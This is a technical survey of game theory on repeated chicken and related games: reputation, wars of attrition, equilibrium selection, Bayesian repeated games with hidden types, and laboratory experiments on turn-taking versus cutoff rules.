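Two identical players in chicken do worse than bargainers. Their reputations grow at the same rate however rare tough types are, so if they are equally likely to be tough, neither yields at the start and both still expect a payoff of −1. A bargainer can imitate someone who asks for a little more than half, but in this version of chicken the only tough type to imitate is one who always plays hawk.

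### From continuous time back to rounds

The derivation assumed that a player who yields once yields forever. In a game played in rounds, the players could instead take turns or fight again later, for example. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 7* that reputation models give sharp predictions when the player without private information is impatient, but are generally intractable when both players look ahead and can build reputations.

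Chicken is an exception. In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) prove that for a class of repeated games, all equilibria approach the war of attrition as the rounds become very short. Their main theorem covers games in which the players move one after the other within each round. A corollary extends the result on payoffs to simultaneous moves if the game has strictly conflicting interests. In such a game, the best reply to a player's commitment gives the committed player the highest possible payoff and the other player only the guaranteed payoff. Chicken meets this condition because the best reply to a player who always plays hawk is dove, which gives the hawk h, the highest payoff in the matrix, and the dove −d, the guaranteed payoff.

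Stag hunt with simultaneous moves fails this test. The best reply to a player who always hunts the stag is to hunt it too, and each player then gets much more than the minimum the other player could hold them to.

The theorem also requires both players to have the same discount factor, to see all past moves and to know each other's normal payoffs. Each must have some chance of being tough, and no other kind of committed player can exist. This last condition is restrictive because if some players might be committed to tit-for-tat, for example, playing dove for the first time would no longer prove that a player was normal, and the argument that early doves are punished would not hold as it stands.

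Within these limits, a fixed chance that each player is tough, however small, narrows the folk theorem's huge range of payoffs to a single pair once the rounds are short enough.

A war over reputation can end without a winner if the players choose how hard to fight. In Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting*, players compete in a series of battles, each for a prize of 1, and some are automatons that always spend 1. Rational players imitate them in early battles, hoping to be the only one left with a reputation for all-out fighting. As the battles go on, each survivor becomes more afraid that the others really are automatons, until this fear outweighs the possible gain. All the rational players then stop imitating the automatons in the same battle, which leaves none of them with the reputation.

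### Many types and many equilibria

So far, all normal players have had the same known h. If h varies continuously and is private, players with more to gain hold out longer, and nobody has to randomise. But in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) discovered a new problem with this case while studying fights between animals.

In their model, each contestant privately knows the value v of winning, and fighting costs each of them 1 per unit of time. In chicken, the counterpart of v is the ratio of the gain from winning to the cost of fighting on, (h + d)/(c − d − h), which rises with h. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a contestant in the symmetric equilibrium gives up at time −v − ln(1 − v), which is 0.19 for v = 0.5.

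There is also an equilibrium for every degree of asymmetry. If y₁ and y₂ are the values at which players 1 and 2 give up at a particular time, the equilibrium conditions require only that y₁/(1 − y₁) be a fixed multiple of y₂/(1 − y₂), and the model does not determine the multiple. If it is 9, a player 1 with v = 0.9 gives up at the same time as a player 2 with v = 0.5.

| Multiple | Player 1 with v = 0.5 gives up at | Player 2 with v = 0.5 gives up at | Player 1 gives up first |
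|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 82% |
| 99 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 96% |

The players draw their values from the same distribution in every row. They differ only in a visible label, such as age or color, that doesn't affect payoffs. If everyone expects older animals to be aggressive, younger ones do best to give up early, which makes aggression worthwhile for the older ones. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that such equilibria could explain pecking orders, with occasional serious challenges from lower-ranked animals that happen to value the prize highly.

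Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that the form of the multiplicity depends on the distribution of values near the bottom of its range. They integrate the hazard rate divided by the value, f(x)/[x(1 − F(x))], starting from the bottom of the range. If the integral is infinite, as with the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the players' relative aggressiveness is undetermined. If it is finite, as with a Pareto distribution with a positive minimum, the fraction of one player's types that give up immediately is undetermined.

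### Choosing among the equilibria

Nalebuff and Riley found that a small chance of meeting someone who never gives up removes the multiplicity of equilibria. Without such players, the time a contestant is willing to fight grows without limit as v approaches 1, so the two sides have no final stopping time to match. With them, every ordinary contestant gives up by some finite time. The last ordinary contestants on both sides must stop at the same time, because anyone still fighting after all the ordinary contestants on their side have quit will never give up, and this requirement fixes the multiple.

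In chicken, dominant hawks can fill this role. If the range of h includes them, it can select an equilibrium in the war of attrition, much as wide uncertainty did in a single round.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero compare this refinement with another, in which the winner's loss depends partly on how long she was prepared to fight and not only on how long the fight lasted. They prove that the two are equivalent and that, when the players are otherwise identical, both select the symmetric equilibrium. In a note in their appendix, they also prove that the refinements select a single equilibrium whether or not the possible values have an upper limit. The note withdraws a restriction stated in their abstract, where they require such a limit, which would exclude common choices such as the exponential distribution.

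The symmetric result depends on giving both players the same small chance of never giving up. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.1% for player 1 and 0.9% for player 2. With uniform values, the same equations match a player 1 with v = 0.9 to a player 2 with v = 0.49, almost as in the second row of the table. Making both chances a thousand times smaller would hardly change this, since their ratio would still be 9. The refinement therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of equilibrium with an assumption about the ratio of two very small probabilities, and that ratio would be difficult to measure.

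Kreps and Wilson anticipated this kind of problem. They suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by cleverly choosing the small initial uncertainty, and they wrote that nothing in game theory would help with the choice.

### Knowing one's own stakes

A government in a crisis may be unsure how much it would gain from winning. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) ask whether learning more about that gain makes disaster more or less likely. In their model, two parties escalate until one concedes or a random disaster occurs. The party that concedes gets 1 and the other gets 1 plus its benefit from winning, while a disaster leaves both with 0. The two benefits are independent, and each party sees only its own estimate. To select an equilibrium, Sorokin and Winter give both parties the same small chance of never conceding and let that chance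 shrink to zero.

They prove that if both parties' private estimates become more accurate while the average benefit stays the same, the crisis is more likely to end peacefully and both parties are better off on average. The table shows the chance of peace when the true benefit is uniformly distributed between 0 and B.

| B | Parties know only the average | Parties know their own benefit exactly |
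|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 10 | 29% | 53% |

Better information makes parties with little to gain concede sooner and parties with a lot to gain hold out longer. On average, each party is willing to bear exactly as much risk as before, but the earlier concessions matter more because the crisis ends as soon as either party concedes.

Higher stakes, by contrast, make peace less likely. If benefits lie between 0 and 1 and higher values become more common, raising the average from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance of peace falls from 87% to 81%. Each party's expected payoff also falls, from 1.155 to 1.120, even though winning is worth more.

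In this model, the chance of peace doesn't depend on how quickly escalation becomes dangerous. If each step carries more risk, the parties stop after fewer steps, and the total risk they run stays the same. Sorokin and Winter conclude that we can't assume measures such as hotlines and buffer zones make peace more likely if they only slow the build-up of risk, though they may help in other ways.

When only one party learns more, the effect depends on whether the two start out equally well informed. If they do, a small improvement in one party's information raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. If they don't, improving one party's information can lower the chance of peace. In one example with B = 1, party 2 knows its benefit exactly and party 1 knows little more than the average. Party 1 then concedes so early against most opponents that peace is more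 than 99.99% likely. Fully informing party 1 would reduce this to 87%.

Sorokin and Winter assume that the two sides' benefits are independent, so they make no claim about information on something both sides want, such as the amount of oil in a disputed field.

### In the laboratory

When the rules make yielding final, people in experiments behave much as the theory of attrition predicts. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, had subjects play 3,800 wars of attrition based on a model of two firms in an overcrowded market. Each firm has to decide when to leave, and the theory predicts that the less efficient one will leave first. It usually did, and subjects left at times surprisingly close to the model's exact predictions. Describing the payoffs as losses instead of gains made little difference.

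That experiment tested whether people with different private payoffs leave in the right order. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2015) tested whether people imitate stubborn types. It used Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, with inflexible bargainers that the experimenters introduced. Subjects did imitate these bargainers, and some others made opening demands that gave the inflexible bargainers what they wanted. But subjects made aggressive demands too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts.

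Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where the source of stubborn behavior is well established. Their subjects had been told that inflexible bargainers existed, but each of two governments would have to guess how likely the other was to be inflexible. These guesses matter because, in the equations above, a fivefold difference between two small probabilities of being inflexible makes one side yield immediately 80% of the time.

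Willingness to imitate also varies between people. Malik, Mihm and colleagues used a similar design in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* and found that men were more likely than women to imitate inflexible bargainers when subjects did not know each other's gender. The difference disappeared when they did know. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

These experiments don't test the prediction that a player who has yielded once in repeated chicken will go on yielding. In the experiments, a firm that leaves the market or a bargainer who accepts an offer has finished playing. In repeated chicken, a driver who swerves in one round can drive straight in the next, and only the other player's beliefs make that a bad idea. Subjects who can change their minds might well try fighting again.

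## Which long-run payoffs patient players can sustain

Under the folk theorem, patient players who know every payoff can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than they can guarantee themselves. When players have fixed private types, no type can be allowed to gain by imitating another that gets better treatment, as normal players in the war of attrition imitate tough ones. This includes imitating another type only while it benefits them, then breaking the agreement and accepting the punishment.

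### Imitating and quitting

The results are simplest without discounting, when players care only about their average payoff over an endless game, so the payoffs from any finite number of rounds don't matter. In the early 1990s, Shalev and Koren worked out which payoffs are possible in equilibrium in this case, Shalev for games where one player may have a hidden type and Koren for games where both may. Forges and Salomon, in *Bayesian repeated games and reputation*, add an assumption that turns Koren's result into inequalities one can check by hand.

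Suppose the players announce their types at the start. An agreement specifies, for each pair of announced types, how often they will use each pair of actions. Let u(t; s, r) be the average payoff of a player whose true type is t, who announced s, and whose opponent announced r. Let v(t) be type t's guaranteed payoff, and q(r) the probability that the opponent's type is r. Players can sustain the agreement exactly when, for all types t and s,

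Σ q(r) u(t; t, r) ≥ Σ q(r) max{u(t; s, r), v(t)},

where both sums run over the opponent's types r.

The left side is the payoff from telling the truth. The right side is the payoff from claiming to be type s, learning the opponent's type, and then either following the agreement or quitting and getting v(t). Incentive compatibility requires only that no type gain by imitating another. This inequality is stricter because the impostor can also quit. When s = t, it requires that the player get at least v(t) against every type of opponent, not just on average.

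Take the earlier stag hunt with c = 1 and d = 3, where h is −1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, and types are fixed. The guaranteed payoffs are −2 and 1. Consider this agreement:

- Two players with h = −1 always play dove.
- Two players with h = 2 always play hawk.
- In a mixed pair, the player with h = 2 plays hawk in 60% of rounds and dove in the rest, while the other always plays dove.

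The mixed pair get 1.2 and −1.8, so each does 0.2 better than under permanent mutual hawk.

| True type | Tells the truth | Claims to be the other type |
|---|---|---|
| h = −1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1.8) = −0.36 | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.88 |
| h = 2 | 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16 | 1 |

A hostile player who claims to be peaceful would quit no matter whom he faced, because quitting earns him 1 and the agreement would give him at most 0. Neither type gains by lying, so the players can sustain these payoffs.

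### What the inequality assumes

Both players must know their own payoffs, and each must have a single punishment that holds every type of opponent to its guaranteed payoff. Forges and Salomon add the second condition. The common matrix meets it because, for every value of h, a player does worse when the opponent plays hawk than when the opponent plays dove.

One of their examples shows how punishment can fail otherwise. An informed player chooses top or bottom, and the other player chooses left or right. The informed player's first type gets 1 at top left and 0 elsewhere, and the second type gets 1 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the other player knew the type, it could hold the informed player to 0 by playing right against the first type and left against the second. If it doesn't know the type and plays left with probability x, the first type can get up to x and the second up to 1 −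 x, so it cannot hold both to 0.

The punisher can hold both types to a payoff of 1/4 at once by reacting to how often the informed player has chosen each row. No fixed mixture can do this, and no strategy can hold both types to 0. An agreement that gave each type 0 would therefore satisfy the inequality but still fail, because the informed player could do better by concealing his type.

### Why the players may as well reveal their types at once

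Equilibria without discounting can be complicated, with players revealing their types little by little over thousands of rounds. Koren showed that every equilibrium without discounting has the same payoffs as one in which the players reveal their types at the start, and Forges and Salomon proved a version of this result.

Under Bayes' rule, the players' beliefs about each other's types must eventually settle down. From then on, their actions reveal nothing new and follow some fixed pattern, whose average determines the players' payoffs.

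Once the pattern is fixed, learning the opponent's type gives neither player a reason to abandon it, because each already knows their own payoffs and these don't depend on the opponent's type. If they did, as in the oil field dispute, a player who learned the opponent's type might want to abandon the pattern.

Finally, the rounds in which the players were learning carry no weight in the average. Moving all the revelation to the first round therefore costs nothing. (If there are more types than actions, the players need several rounds to announce them, which also costs nothing.)

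### The value of quitting

Forges and Salomon use Koren's version of the earlier battle of the sexes to measure how much the chance to quit matters. The man prefers the prizefight and the woman prefers the ballet. A normal player gets 3 if both go to that player's favorite, 1 if both go to the other's favorite, and 0 if they go separately. A greedy player gets 3 from their own favorite and 1 from the other's, with or without company. Each player is normal with probability p.

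Under the efficient plan, two normal people toss a coin each evening to choose where to go together. If only one person is greedy, they both go to that person's favorite. If both are greedy, they go separately.

Suppose a mediator can bind both players to the plan before either learns the other's type. A normal woman who tells the truth expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If she claims to be greedy, she gets 3 when he is normal, but when he is greedy she sits alone at the ballet and gets 0, so she expects 3p. Telling the truth is at least as good if 1 + p ≥ 3p, so the plan works when p is at most 1/2.

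If repetition replaces the mediator, she can break the agreement instead of continuing to sit there alone. The worst he can then do is go to the ballet with probability 1/4, which limits her payoff to 3/4. Her payoff from lying rises to 3p + 0.75(1 − p), so the plan works only when p is at most 1/5.

Koren found a plan that works for some other beliefs. A normal man always goes to the ballet with the woman. If the man says he is greedy, a normal woman goes to the prizefight with him on three evenings out of four and to the ballet alone on the fourth. This works as long as the woman is normal with probability at most 1/6, however likely the man is to be normal. The evening apart is wasteful, but it makes claiming to be greedy less attractive to a normal man.

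### A game of chicken with no equilibrium

Sometimes no plan works. In Forges and Salomon's main example, a university department needs one of two colleagues to attend a meeting. Dove means attending, hawk means staying away, and h is the value of a colleague's time. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the common matrix with c = 1 and d = 0. Someone who attends then gets 0, someone who stays away while the other attends gets h, and if neither attends, each gets h − 1.

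Normal colleagues have an h between 0 and 1, so two of them play chicken. Greedy colleagues have an h above 2 and would stay away even if nobody else went. A normal colleague is guaranteed a payoff of 0, and a greedy one is guaranteed h − 1.

Let h be 0.5 for normal colleagues and 20 for greedy ones. The proof considers each kind of pair:

1. Two greedy colleagues each need at least 19. If either attended, they would share at most 20, so both must always stay away.
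2. A greedy colleague paired with a normal one also needs at least 19, out of a possible 20. Attending costs him 20 each time, so he can attend at most one meeting in 20. The normal colleague attends nearly all of them and gets almost nothing.
3. A normal colleague who claims to be greedy gets nearly 0.5 from a normal partner, who attends for her. If her partner is greedy, the agreement has them both stay away, which would give her −0.5. She quits, attends, and gets 0. So lying costs her almost nothing against a greedy partner.
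4. Telling the truth must therefore give her nearly 0.5 against a normal partner. It must do the same for him. But two normal colleagues can share at most 0.5 between them, since one has to attend.

So no agreement satisfies everyone, and the game without discounting has no equilibrium. Forges and Salomon prove this whenever greedy types are greedy enough and both players are likely enough to be normal. With these numbers, the best the players can do is let the greedy colleague attend one meeting in 20 while the normal one stays away. If each is normal with probability p, a normal colleague expects 0.25p + 0.025(1 − p) from telling the truth and 0.475p from lying. Lying is better once p is above 10%, so no equilibrium exists above that point.

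If greed were less extreme, with h = 4 for greedy colleagues, an equilibrium would exist for every p. A greedy and a normal colleague could then agree that the normal one attends alone 60% of the time, the greedy one attends alone 20% of the time, and nobody attends the other 20%. Under this agreement, a normal colleague who claimed to be greedy would get 0.2 against a normal partner, less than the 0.25 from taking turns.

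In Koren's earlier example with no equilibrium, no agreement could give both players strictly more than their guaranteed payoffs if either player was greedy. Forges and Salomon add a third action to the meeting game so that such an agreement exists for every pair of types, and there is still no equilibrium.

An equilibrium can fail to exist only when both players have hidden types. If only one does, and both know their own payoffs, Shalev's result implies that an equilibrium always exists. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* (2015) derives a consequence for a single meeting at which the informed player announces a type and both players then approve or reject a plan. Some plan will always win approval if the uninformed player has one punishment that works against every type, but there may be no such plan otherwise.

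### What discounting restores

An equilibrium exists for any discount factor below 1. Forges and Salomon construct a family of equilibria for the meeting game, all wars of attrition in which normal colleagues stay away until one gives in. From then on, that person attends most meetings but may skip a small share, which the other attends instead. This share must be less than 1/h for the greedy type, which is 5% here, or a greedy winner would refuse the deal.

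If both colleagues are normal with probability 0.9 and the loser may skip 4% of meetings, very patient normal colleagues get about 0.02 each, compared with 0.25 from taking turns. If the loser may skip no meetings, the outcome is the earlier war of attrition, with greedy colleagues as the tough players.

Discounting lowers the payoff from waiting. Without it, a normal player always prefers to wait a little longer in case the other gives in, so the war of attrition never ends. When players discount, the time they spend holding out separates normal types from greedy ones, which an announcement at the start could not do. As δ approaches 1, the payoffs in these equilibria converge, but the game at the limit has no equilibrium, so treating very patient players as if they did not discount at all can be a serious mistake.

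### Agreements that hold whatever the players believe

So far, whether an agreement works has depended on the probabilities of the types. Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, study equilibria that do not depend on these probabilities. In a belief-free equilibrium, after every history, each player's plan is a best reply to the opponent's plan, whatever the opponent's type. The players do not need the common prior that Harsanyi assumed, and they do not need to update by Bayes' rule.

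Permanent peace in chicken can be belief-free. Let c = 3 and d = 1, and let each player have either h = 1 or h = 2.5, where the type with h = 2.5 is a dominant hawk. Both players play dove. If either plays hawk, both play hawk for the next ten rounds and then return to dove. If either plays dove during those ten rounds, the ten rounds start again.

At δ = 0.99, a player with h = 2.5 gains 2.5 by breaking the peace and then loses 0.5 in each of ten rounds, a total loss of about 4.7 after discounting. A player with h = 1 would save 1 by swerving during the fighting, but that would restart the ten rounds and add at least one more round of −2, a loss of about 1.8 after discounting. So no player gains by deviating, whatever she believes about the other player.

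A similar scheme works in both chicken and stag hunt if players are patient enough and every type's h is below c by some margin. A type with h above c can guarantee itself more than 0, so it would reject permanent peace. This result looks much more hopeful than the war of attrition because dominant hawks, unlike players committed to hawk, respond to threats.

Hörner and Lovo require agreements that treat types differently to meet the participation and imitation conditions against each type of opponent separately. The stag hunt agreement with the 60% rule meets this requirement, but the couple's efficient plan fails it for every p, because a normal woman facing a normal man gets 2 from telling the truth and 3 from lying.

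Hörner and Lovo prove that sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs in the interior of the set of payoffs that meet these conditions. The set can be empty, as it is in the meeting game whenever the game without discounting has no equilibrium. Many auctions and standard models of competing firms do have belief-free equilibria. A sequel by Hörner, Lovo and Tomala, also called *Belief-free equilibria in games with incomplete information*, extends the analysis to any number of players and identifies which arrangements of private information guarantee that such equilibria exist.

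### How often players need to reveal something

Belief-free equilibria usually leave out some payoffs that players with particular beliefs could achieve. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, seeks to describe the full set of equilibrium payoffs with discounting, starting with one informed player who has two possible types. He imposes two conditions: after every history each player must expect at least their guaranteed payoff, and neither type of the informed player may gain by imitating the other. He proves that, apart from some borderline games, any payoffs that meet these conditions are close to what patient players get in some equilibrium where the informed player reveals information in a limited number of rounds.

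This set is typically larger than the set without discounting. In the stag hunt with c = 1 and d = 3, suppose everyone knows that player 2 has h = −1, while player 1 has h = −1 with probability 0.8 and h = 2 with probability 0.2. Without discounting, player 2 must get at least −2 against each of player 1's types. A hostile player 1 (h = 2) can then get at most 4/3, which he gets if two thirds of the time he plays hawk and she plays dove.

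With discounting, a hostile player 1 can get about 1.5. At δ = 0.99, the first 69 rounds carry half the total weight. In those rounds, both types of player 1 play hawk and player 2 plays dove. Player 1 then reveals his type, and both players play dove forever if he is peaceful and hawk forever if he is hostile. A hostile player 1 gets 2 in each of the first 69 rounds and 1 in each round after that.

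Player 2 gets about −1.5 against a peaceful partner and −2.5 against a hostile one. She expects −1.7, which is better than the −2 she would get by refusing. Although −2.5 is below her guaranteed payoff, she accepts the risk because she does not yet know which type she is facing. Without discounting, the rounds before she finds out would not affect her payoff.

*Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) extends the result to more types and to several informed players, and shows how to calculate the set of sustainable payoffs. The calculation starts with payoffs that are acceptable to everyone when nobody ever reveals anything. It then repeatedly adds payoffs from play that opens with either a stretch in which all types act alike, as in the 69 rounds above, or a round in which some types act differently.

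This result is not obvious, because rare histories might require a great deal of revelation even though beliefs must settle down and players can therefore learn much only a few times. Some equilibrium payoffs do require it when there is no discounting and players may not know their own payoffs. Pęski's proof that his set is complete requires a range of belief-free equilibria to exist, so it does not cover the meeting game. In 2014 he described the general case as open.

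The set of sustainable payoffs also depends on which player is more patient. *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* (Cripps and Thomas, 2000) shows that when the informed player is far more patient than the other, the informed player's payoffs must nearly satisfy Shalev's conditions for no discounting. In the example, a hostile player 1 would again be limited to about 4/3, because player 2 would tolerate only a limited number of bad rounds, and those rounds would count for very little to a far more patient player 1. Extra patience can therefore lower the highest payoff he can get. The conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) points out that if the uninformed player stays impatient, some payoffs that meet them cannot be achieved, however patient the informed player is.

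Cripps and Thomas find that something close to the ordinary folk theorem holds when the two players are equally patient. If one player is very likely to be a particular type, and both players are patient enough, they can sustain nearly any payoffs that this type and the other player could sustain if preferences were known.

### When patience is hidden

A player may know the other's h but not how much the other cares about the future. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study this in a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 3 from each of its payoffs gives the common matrix with h = 1 and c = d = 3. If both discount factors are known, trigger strategies sustain cooperation when each factor is at least 1/3.

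If discount factors are hidden, a player with δ above 1/3 must also believe the other player is likely enough to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The required probability is (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 50% at δ = 0.5 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. More patient players accept more risk because they value future cooperation more. Maor and Solan's equilibrium conditions also require players who defect to think cooperation unlikely enough to justify defecting.

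These requirements can start a spiral like the one in a single round of stag hunt. Suppose each player's δ is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Players with δ below 1/3 never cooperate, so the chance of meeting a cooperator is at most 2/3. At that chance, players with δ below 3/7 won't cooperate either, which lowers the maximum chance to 4/7. This continues until only players with δ of at least 1/2 cooperate. Both players then cooperate in 25% of pairs, compared with 44% if they could see each other's patience.

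Players can sometimes do better by signaling for a short period first than by using trigger strategies from the first round. Maor and Solan give an example in which this signaling makes later cooperation possible when immediate cooperation is not. They also find that a very small amount of uncertainty about patience can't destroy cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, under either of their two definitions of "very small," but that it can in some other games under one of those definitions.

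*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) considers players who know each other's patience only approximately. Players can weight the rounds in any way, as long as the weights never increase over time and add up to 1. The distance between two sets of weights is the largest gap between them in any round. An equilibrium is robust if one pair of strategies is nearly optimal, with nearly the same payoffs, for all weights within a small distance of each other.

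Neyman states, without giving the proof, that every two-player repeated game with a hidden type on one side has robust equilibria. Very patient players benefit most from this. When δ is 0.99 or more, no round has a weight above 0.01, so the weights that two such players give to the same round differ by at most 0.01, and they hardly need to know exactly how patient the other is. By contrast, players with δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6 give the first round weights that differ by 0.3. Neyman gives no such result for hidden types on both sides, and notes that robustness can fail there in games of pure conflict.

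### Testing a proposed payoff

To test whether patient players with fixed private types can sustain a proposed payoff in the common matrix:

1. Calculate each type's guaranteed payoff, the larger of h − c and −d. If the proposal is permanent peace and every h is clearly below c, it passes and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
2. Otherwise, write down how often each pair of types would use each pair of actions. Check that every type gets at least its guaranteed payoff against every opponent it might meet.
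3. For each false claim, calculate the impostor's payoff against each type of opponent. Replace any figure below the guaranteed payoff with the guaranteed payoff, and only then take the average. Averaging first would give a limit of 1/2 instead of 1/5 in the couple's game.
4. If an impostor gains, try making the imitated type's treatment less attractive to others, even at some cost, as the colleagues with h = 4 do by sometimes both missing the meeting.
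5. See whether telling the truth is best against each type of opponent separately. If it is, errors in the estimated probabilities do not matter.
6. If no agreement passes, ask how the players discount. Equally patient players may still reach the payoff through a long opening in which all types act alike, or through a war of attrition. If only one player has a hidden type and that player is far more patient than the other, a payoff for that player that clearly fails the test is out of reach.
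7. Check that the players would carry out the punishments, because the inequality guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In the couple's game, a greedy man has to spend one evening in four at the ballet to hold her to 3/4, and he might prefer not to bother.

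## Repeated play when types are redrawn each round

If nature redraws types every round, a player who fights today shows only that she wanted today's prize. Her opponent learns nothing about her type tomorrow, so she can't gain by pretending to be tough, and the players have no reason to fight a war of attrition. They still have to settle who gives way in each round, ideally the one with less to gain.

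### A new prize every round

In an example of chicken with c = 3 and d = 1, each player's h is 1.2 or 1.8 with equal chance, drawn independently in every round. Hawk's expected payoff exceeds dove's by h − 2p, where p is the chance that the opponent plays hawk. In the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, high types always play hawk and low types play hawk with probability 0.2. So p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which makes a low type indifferent between hawk and dove, since 1.2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. The expected payoff is −0.6 for a low type and 1.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 0 for a high type, for an average of −0.3.

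The players can repeat this equilibrium forever, but they have better options.

| Pattern of play | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|
| Symmetric one-round equilibrium | −0.3 |
| Each plays hawk only when high | −0.1 |
| Both always play dove | 0 |
| Take turns playing hawk | 0.25 |
| The player with the higher h plays hawk | 0.325 |

When the players take turns, the hawk gets 1.5 on average and the dove gets −1, so each averages 0.25. In a quarter of rounds, though, the player whose turn it is has h = 1.2 and the other has h = 1.8. Giving the prize to the wrong player then costs the pair 0.6, or 0.075 per player averaged over all rounds. Avoiding that loss raises the average to 0.325. (A coin toss can settle ties.)

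Taking turns requires no patience, because each round's play is already an equilibrium of that round, whatever the two types are. If player 1 is sure to play hawk this round, player 2 gets −1 from dove and at most −1.2 from hawk. If player 2 is sure to play dove, player 1 gets h from hawk and 0 from dove. Taking turns therefore remains an equilibrium even when the players know which round is last. The players only have to agree on who plays hawk first, and they don't need to know how likely each type is.

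Patience starts to matter if hawk is a dominant strategy for some types. If the high value is 2.4 instead of 1.8, for example, a high type who is supposed to swerve would gain 0.4 by playing hawk. A threat to return to the symmetric one-round equilibrium, where the average payoff is now 0, deters this if δ is at least about 0.24.

Redrawing types doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. In the original example, player 1 always playing hawk and player 2 always playing dove is also an equilibrium in every round, with payoffs of 1.5 and −1. Player 2 is stuck because both players expect this pattern, even though nobody believes that player 1 is especially tough.

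### What silence costs

Without talk, the players in this example can't do better on average than taking turns. Each has four possible plans for a round: always hawk, always dove, hawk only when high, and hawk only when low. The best of the sixteen combinations is for one player always to play hawk and the other always dove, which gives the pair 0.5 in total. Randomising can't beat this, because neither player's choice can depend on the other's current h.

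Past play doesn't help either. An action may reveal a player's h for that round, but only once the round is over, and h is then redrawn. To reach 0.325, the players need some way to compare their needs before they move.

### Turns or cutoffs

Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, designed a game to test whether people take turns or act on their private values. In each round, each player privately draws a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and chooses whether to enter or stay out. A player who enters alone gets her number. If both enter, each gets a third of her own number. A player who stays out gets 0.

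Entering is a dominant action because a third of a positive number is more than zero. The game is therefore not strictly chicken, though it shares chicken's problem of getting exactly one player to take the prize.

Besides taking turns, the players can cooperate by using a cutoff, such as entering only when their own type is 3 or more. This cutoff differs from the single-round equilibrium cutoffs because a player of type 2 would gain that round by entering and stays out only to preserve future cooperation.

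| Plan for both players | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|
| Always enter | 1.00 |
| Enter on 2 or more | 1.31 |
| Enter on 3 or more | 1.44 |
| Enter on 4 or more | 1.32 |
| Take turns | 1.50 |
| Only the player with the higher number enters | 1.90 |

Kaplan and Ruffle chose the numbers so that taking turns and the best cutoff would pay nearly the same. The two payoffs are far apart in the chicken example because a collision is a disaster, while in Kaplan and Ruffle's game both players still earn something when they collide. With two equally likely types in the common matrix, the two values of h must differ by more than c − d for playing hawk only as the high type to beat taking turns. The range of h that makes the game chicken is exactly c − d wide, so at least one type must then have a dominant action.

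If the game has no end, trigger strategies can support either plan. Taking turns requires a δ of at least 0.679, because a player who draws a 5 out of turn is tempted to enter. The cutoff of 3 requires a δ of at least 0.732, and each player must also see the other's number after the round. Otherwise a player could enter on a 2 and let her partner assume she had drawn a 4.

### How people cooperated

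In the experiment, 124 students at Ben-Gurion University played this game in fixed pairs for 80 rounds. Half were in a treatment called After and learned their partner's number at the end of each round. The other half were in Never and learned only whether their partner had entered. Since everyone knew which round was the last, players who cared only about money should have entered every time.

Most subjects used cutoffs. In the After treatment, they entered 16% of the time when they drew a 1, 29% when they drew a 2 and 86% when they drew a 3. In the Never treatment, the rates were 31%, 54% and 89%. Only one of the 31 pairs in After took turns, starting in round 33, and two of the 31 in Never did. Kaplan and Ruffle had expected more turn taking in Never, where partners couldn't check each other's cutoffs.

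Partners often settled on the same rule without discussing it. If "always enter" is counted as a cutoff, both partners used the same cutoff in 22 of the 30 cutoff pairs in After and in 16 of the 28 in Never. The cutoffs in the other 12 Never pairs were only one number apart.

Kaplan and Ruffle considered two explanations for the lack of turn taking. One was that it takes two people to start, and several subjects gave up when their partner didn't respond. The other was that a player can start using a cutoff on her own, and she then stays out only when she has little to lose. To separate these explanations, they ran two more treatments, After100 and Never100, with 130 new subjects. They added 100 to every number but left the payoff for staying out at 0. Taking turns was as hard to coordinate as before, but a player who stayed out on the lowest number now gave up almost as much as one who stayed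 out on the highest.

The table shows which plan best fitted each subject's choices in rounds 11 to 70.

| Best-fitting plan | After | Never | After100 | Never100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 3% | 8% | 73% | 64% |
| Stay out on low numbers | 83% | 72% | 3% | 6% |
| Always enter | 14% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

Nearly everyone who cooperated in the new treatments took turns, so difficulty coordinating can't have been the main obstacle in the old ones. Pairs also began taking turns sooner in After100 than in Never100, even though turns don't depend on the numbers. Someone who stays out on 105 and then enters on 101 is not using a cutoff, and a partner who sees the numbers can recognize this.

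Kaplan and Ruffle conclude that people take turns at tasks that everyone values about equally, such as cleaning duties, and use cutoffs when values vary widely. For example, taxi drivers waiting at a stand serve passengers in order, but when someone phones for a cab, the drivers who are nearby and free volunteer. However, the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of similar values, because adding 100 also increased the advantage of taking turns over the best cutoff from 4% to 33%, and either change could have persuaded subjects to switch.

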